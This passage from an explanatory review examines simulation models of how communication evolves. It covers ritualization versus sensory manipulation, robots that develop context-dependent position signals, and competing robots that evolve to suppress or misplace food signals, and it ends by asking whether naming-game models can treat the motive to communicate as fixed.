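The strength of an agent's action is its brightness times its contrast, and the strength of its reaction is its mobility times its directionality. Communication exists when both products are close to 1, so that agents light up at food and others come. Agents that eat more have more offspring, and mutations occasionally change one of the four numbers.

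The team ran each starting condition 500 times for 1,000 generations.

| At the start | Mobility | Directionality | Brightness | Contrast | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither half exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never evolved |
| Agents approach lights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Less likely |
| Agents light up at food | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | More likely |

When the agents started from scratch, none of the four numbers rose above 0.1, although communication would have helped every agent. When either the action or the reaction already existed, the other could evolve. Biologists call it ritualization when a reaction evolves to an existing action, as with the bared teeth, and sensory manipulation when an action evolves to exploit an existing reaction. Quinn gives a possible example of manipulation in water mites. Females detect prey by vibrations in the water, and males court them by moving their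 legs rapidly, which makes similar vibrations.

Ritualization was more likely partly because lights can become unreliable. Contrast has no effect while agents keep their lights off, so mutations can lower it before the lights are used. When the team fixed contrast at 1, communication became more likely to evolve among agents that already approached lights, but it was still less likely than through ritualization. The team attributed the remaining difference to movement, which helps an agent find food even when there are no lights to follow, whereas a light is useless until another agent responds. To test this, they gave every agent a starting score that cancelled out the benefit of moving, and the two routes no longer differed significantly. The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit well with the blank start, where mobility never evolved.

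Agents on both routes also started very close to communicating. Three of the four numbers were already at their maximum, including contrast for agents that had never used their lights. The simulation is therefore good evidence about which half is easier to add, but weak evidence about how the existing half arose.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips point out that in a few experiments, some pairs of human players created a communication system even though they started with no agreed signals and no separate channel for them. The researchers credit this to an ability to "signal signalhood", or make it obvious to a partner that one is trying to communicate. This requires reasoning about what the partner believes and intends. If they are right, naming games assume much the same ability that let these players succeed.

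### Robots that meet to reproduce

A blank start can succeed without such reasoning if the first half arises by chance. Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues (2016), in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, simulated 100 islands with 50 robots on each. A robot can detect its own position but not the positions of others. At every step it emits one number and receives its nearest neighbour's number, but it can't detect that neighbour's direction or distance. Inherited equations determine which way it moves and what number it emits.

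Whenever two robots come close enough, they automatically have an offspring that combines their equations, with occasional mutations. The program then moves the parents to new places and removes another robot at random to keep the population constant. No fitness function scores the robots to decide which may reproduce. Selection still occurs because each birth leads to a death, so robots that are slow to find a mate tend to die before reproducing. The designers did not reward communication, but they made meeting another robot the only way to pass on equations.

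At first, the robots met only by chance, and their equations for movement made no use of the incoming number. In the island history that Grouchy and colleagues describe, this changed after about five million time steps, when the robots' signals began to track their latitude. An example from later in that run emitted

signal = 4.36 × latitude

A robot at latitude 0.5 thus emits 2.18, and one at −0.2 emits about −0.87. Since each robot knows its own latitude, it needs only the other's number to determine whether to go north or south. Grouchy and colleagues call this indexical communication, in which a signal corresponds directly to the thing it indicates, as with vervet monkeys' alarm calls for particular predators.

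Such a signal contains no information about longitude. Much later in the same run, the number a robot emitted depended on its latitude, its longitude and the number it had just received. Two robots could now find each other in both directions:

1. The robot further north emits the larger number. It moves south, and the other moves north.
2. As their latitudes converge, both signals grow. The signal of the robot further west grows faster and pushes the other's back down.
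3. A larger number now means that the sender is further west, and the robots can close the remaining gap.

The robots can therefore communicate a position in two dimensions by sending one number at a time. An observer who recorded only one robot's signals could not work out where it was, because a small number might mean north, south or east. The meaning depends on the other robot's signal and on how far the exchange has progressed.

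Of the 100 runs, 99 produced at least the simple kind of signal, and nine of these went on to produce the more complex kind. Another ten runs had the channel switched off. The table shows the highest number of births on an island in 100,000 time steps, averaged over the runs of each type.

| What evolved | Runs | Births |
|---|---|---|
| Signals whose meaning depends on the exchange | 9 | 23,890 |
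| Signals that track position | 90 | 20,031 |
| No communication, including the runs without a channel | 11 | 7,560 |

Simple signals accounted for most of the improvement. The more complex scheme added another 19 per cent, but it was rare, so it was probably hard to evolve. The nine runs that produced it were no longer on average than the others, so extra time does not explain their success. Grouchy and colleagues recorded the population too rarely to follow the change step by step. They suggest that eavesdroppers may have encouraged it, because if one side of an exchange reveals a position, a third robot can overhear it and reach the mate first, but they did not test this.

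These results limit what one can conclude from Quinn's argument. The robots had the kind of dedicated channel he objected to, yet communication evolved from nothing almost every time. This was probably because they had to emit some number at every step, and their equations began as random combinations that could include their coordinates. Some signals would have tracked latitude by accident, and a response could then evolve, as in ritualization. Quinn is still right that such a model doesn't explain why agents emit signals before there is a response, since here the program makes the robots emit them.

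### Is it symbolic?

Grouchy and colleagues call the complex scheme symbolic because its signals get their meaning from their relation to other signals. They compare it to the word "eagle", which refers to a bird in "bald eagle" and to good vision in "eagle eyes". They also note that the scheme is arbitrary, because it used the opposite directions in some runs and settled longitude first in others.

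But an arbitrary signal isn't necessarily a symbol. Vervet alarm calls don't resemble predators either, and the paper classes them as indexical. The paper also says that a symbol's meaning depends on a context that people have agreed on within a culture, but the robots inherit their signalling scheme with their equations, and two robots can't agree on a new meaning or learn one.

The paper's methods section more modestly describes what evolved as a stable controller, an engineering term for a mechanism that keeps correcting a difference until it disappears. Here the difference is the gap between two robots, each signal serves as a measurement, and the robots respond by changing direction. That description covers everything they do. Their signals are only about where the two robots are at that moment, whereas a speaker can use the word "eagle" when no eagle is around.

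"Context-dependent signalling" would be a better name. It is still remarkable that such simple robots evolved it, and it goes beyond the minimal naming game in one way, because the robots use their signals to achieve something. But it is not a step towards names, because the robots never refer to a third thing.

### What the designers still supplied

None of these models starts from nothing.

| Model | What an agent can perceive of others | What else it has from the start | What brings success |
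|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | How close its partner is | A partner within range | A score that both partners share |
| Blythe and Scott-Phillips | The nearest light | A light and, unless it starts blank, half of the system | Food |
| Grouchy and colleagues | One number from its nearest neighbour | Its exact coordinates and a signal it can't switch off | Meeting, which always produces offspring |

Some of this is unavoidable, since agents that couldn't perceive one another at all could never communicate. Giving agents their own coordinates helps them much more, and Grouchy and colleagues acknowledge that animals don't normally have this information.

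All three models also remove conflict between agents. Quinn's partners have the same score, and Grouchy's robots both gain from meeting. In Blythe and Scott-Phillips's simulation, an agent can see only the lights of agents with the same four numbers as its own, so a mutant that lit up away from food could neither fool the majority nor follow their lights. Blythe and Scott-Phillips chose this design to study how communication arises separately from how it survives cheating. Their earlier mathematical model suggested that the possibility of dishonesty would further favour ritualization, because an action that exists before anyone reacts to it must already benefit the agent that performs it.

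### When the robots compete

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied the conflict of interest between robots while keeping the robots' design the same. Ten simulated robots searched for food in a square arena three metres across. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points near the food and lost points near the poison. Each could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Robots lost no points for using the light, but only eight could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

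The robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated. The next generation came either from the best individuals or from the best colonies. For each of the four combinations, the researchers evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations and compared them with populations whose blue lights did not work.

| Robots in a colony | Parents of the next generation | Effect of working lights |
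|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | More food |
| Identical | Best individuals | More food |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | More food |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Less food |

When the robots in each colony were identical and selection acted on whole colonies, 12 of the 20 populations came to signal near the food, and their robots were attracted to blue light. In the other eight, robots signalled near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Signalling near the food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197. But no population switched during the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined the system. A population can therefore get stuck with the worse of two conventions, much as in Skyrms's signalling models.

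Unrelated robots selected individually evolved to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20 populations, the others were still attracted to the blue light because of how the signal began. Early on, the robots flashed at random. Since more of them gathered at the food, there was more light there, and approaching it helped robots find food. Once robots were attracted to the light, a competitor could draw them away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, but these colonies still ended up with less food than colonies that could not signal at all.

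In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process more closely in unrelated, competing robots. They measured how well blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell as the robots evolved to hide what they had found. By the end, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time.

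The robots never completely stopped revealing where the food was, because the more they hid it, the less they gained from hiding it further. As the light became less informative, other robots paid less attention to it, so a robot that still lit up near food lost little. Some communication can apparently persist in a population even though every sender would do better without it.

Living organisms show a similar effect. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* describes a selection experiment with bacteria in which a chemical signalling system partly broke down when the interacting cells were less closely related. However, in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) constructed examples in which individuals with conflicting interests still signal honestly, even though the signals cost nothing to produce.

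### Can naming games leave the origin to others?

A defender of naming games can accept all of this but deny that it is a criticism. How a population comes to share words is a separate question from why its members communicate, and a modeller can study the first while holding the motive fixed, as experimenters do with factors they are not testing. In *Interacting robot agents*, Steels described his experiments as testing whether processes such as self-organisation can explain how language forms, adapts and becomes more complex. Nolfi also thinks it reasonable, for now, to build in abilities that would be very unlikely to appear by themselves.

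In a further defence, Arranz and colleagues argue that if a model like Quinn's shows that communication can arise from simple movement and sensing, later models may take communication for granted. Their own judgement that Quinn's case is borderline weakens this argument. The argument also covers only the sort of communication that has evolved in such models. None of the robots in this section learns a word, points at an object or corrects a partner, and naming games usually rely on at least one of these.

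The defence works when the result doesn't depend on why the agents take part. Baronchelli and colleagues calculated that a word's lead grows only if agents discard competing words after more than a third of their successes. That follows from what the agents do in an episode, so it holds whether a scheduler, a payment or an evolved urge brought them together. The defence also works for populations that already communicate and need a word for something new, as people did with unwanted e-mail.

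Holding the motive to communicate fixed fails when the motive would change what the agents do. Suppose "wa" means food is nearby, but only eight of ten agents can fit around the food. In the minimal naming game, a speaker can't mislead anyone, and hearers adopt every word they don't know. Agents selected like Floreano's unrelated robots might say "wa" in the wrong place or keep quiet at the food, and hearers would have reason to stop trusting the word. Holding the motive fixed in a naming game therefore means assuming that agents have shared interests as well as a willingness to talk, and the proof of consensus does not carry over to agents without shared interests.

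The defence is also weak when the designers supplied a form of communication. In the Talking Heads experiment, a speaker pointed to the topic after a failure and the hearer understood the gesture, so the robots used one working system of signals and responses to build another. Without such help, agents may not develop a shared vocabulary, as Vogt and Coumans's selfish game showed. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) calls the evidence that agents can build a system from scratch by statistical learning alone "equivocal". Human participants have made random vocabularies more systematic without feedback on their errors, but simulations have reproduced this only in very small groups.

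Steels did not think the two questions could be kept separate indefinitely. His 2014 chapter describes a spiral in which a more complex society needs a more complex language, which makes a more complex society possible. If he is right, the willingness to cooperate that naming games hold fixed would have changed as language developed, so these models can represent only a short part of that history.
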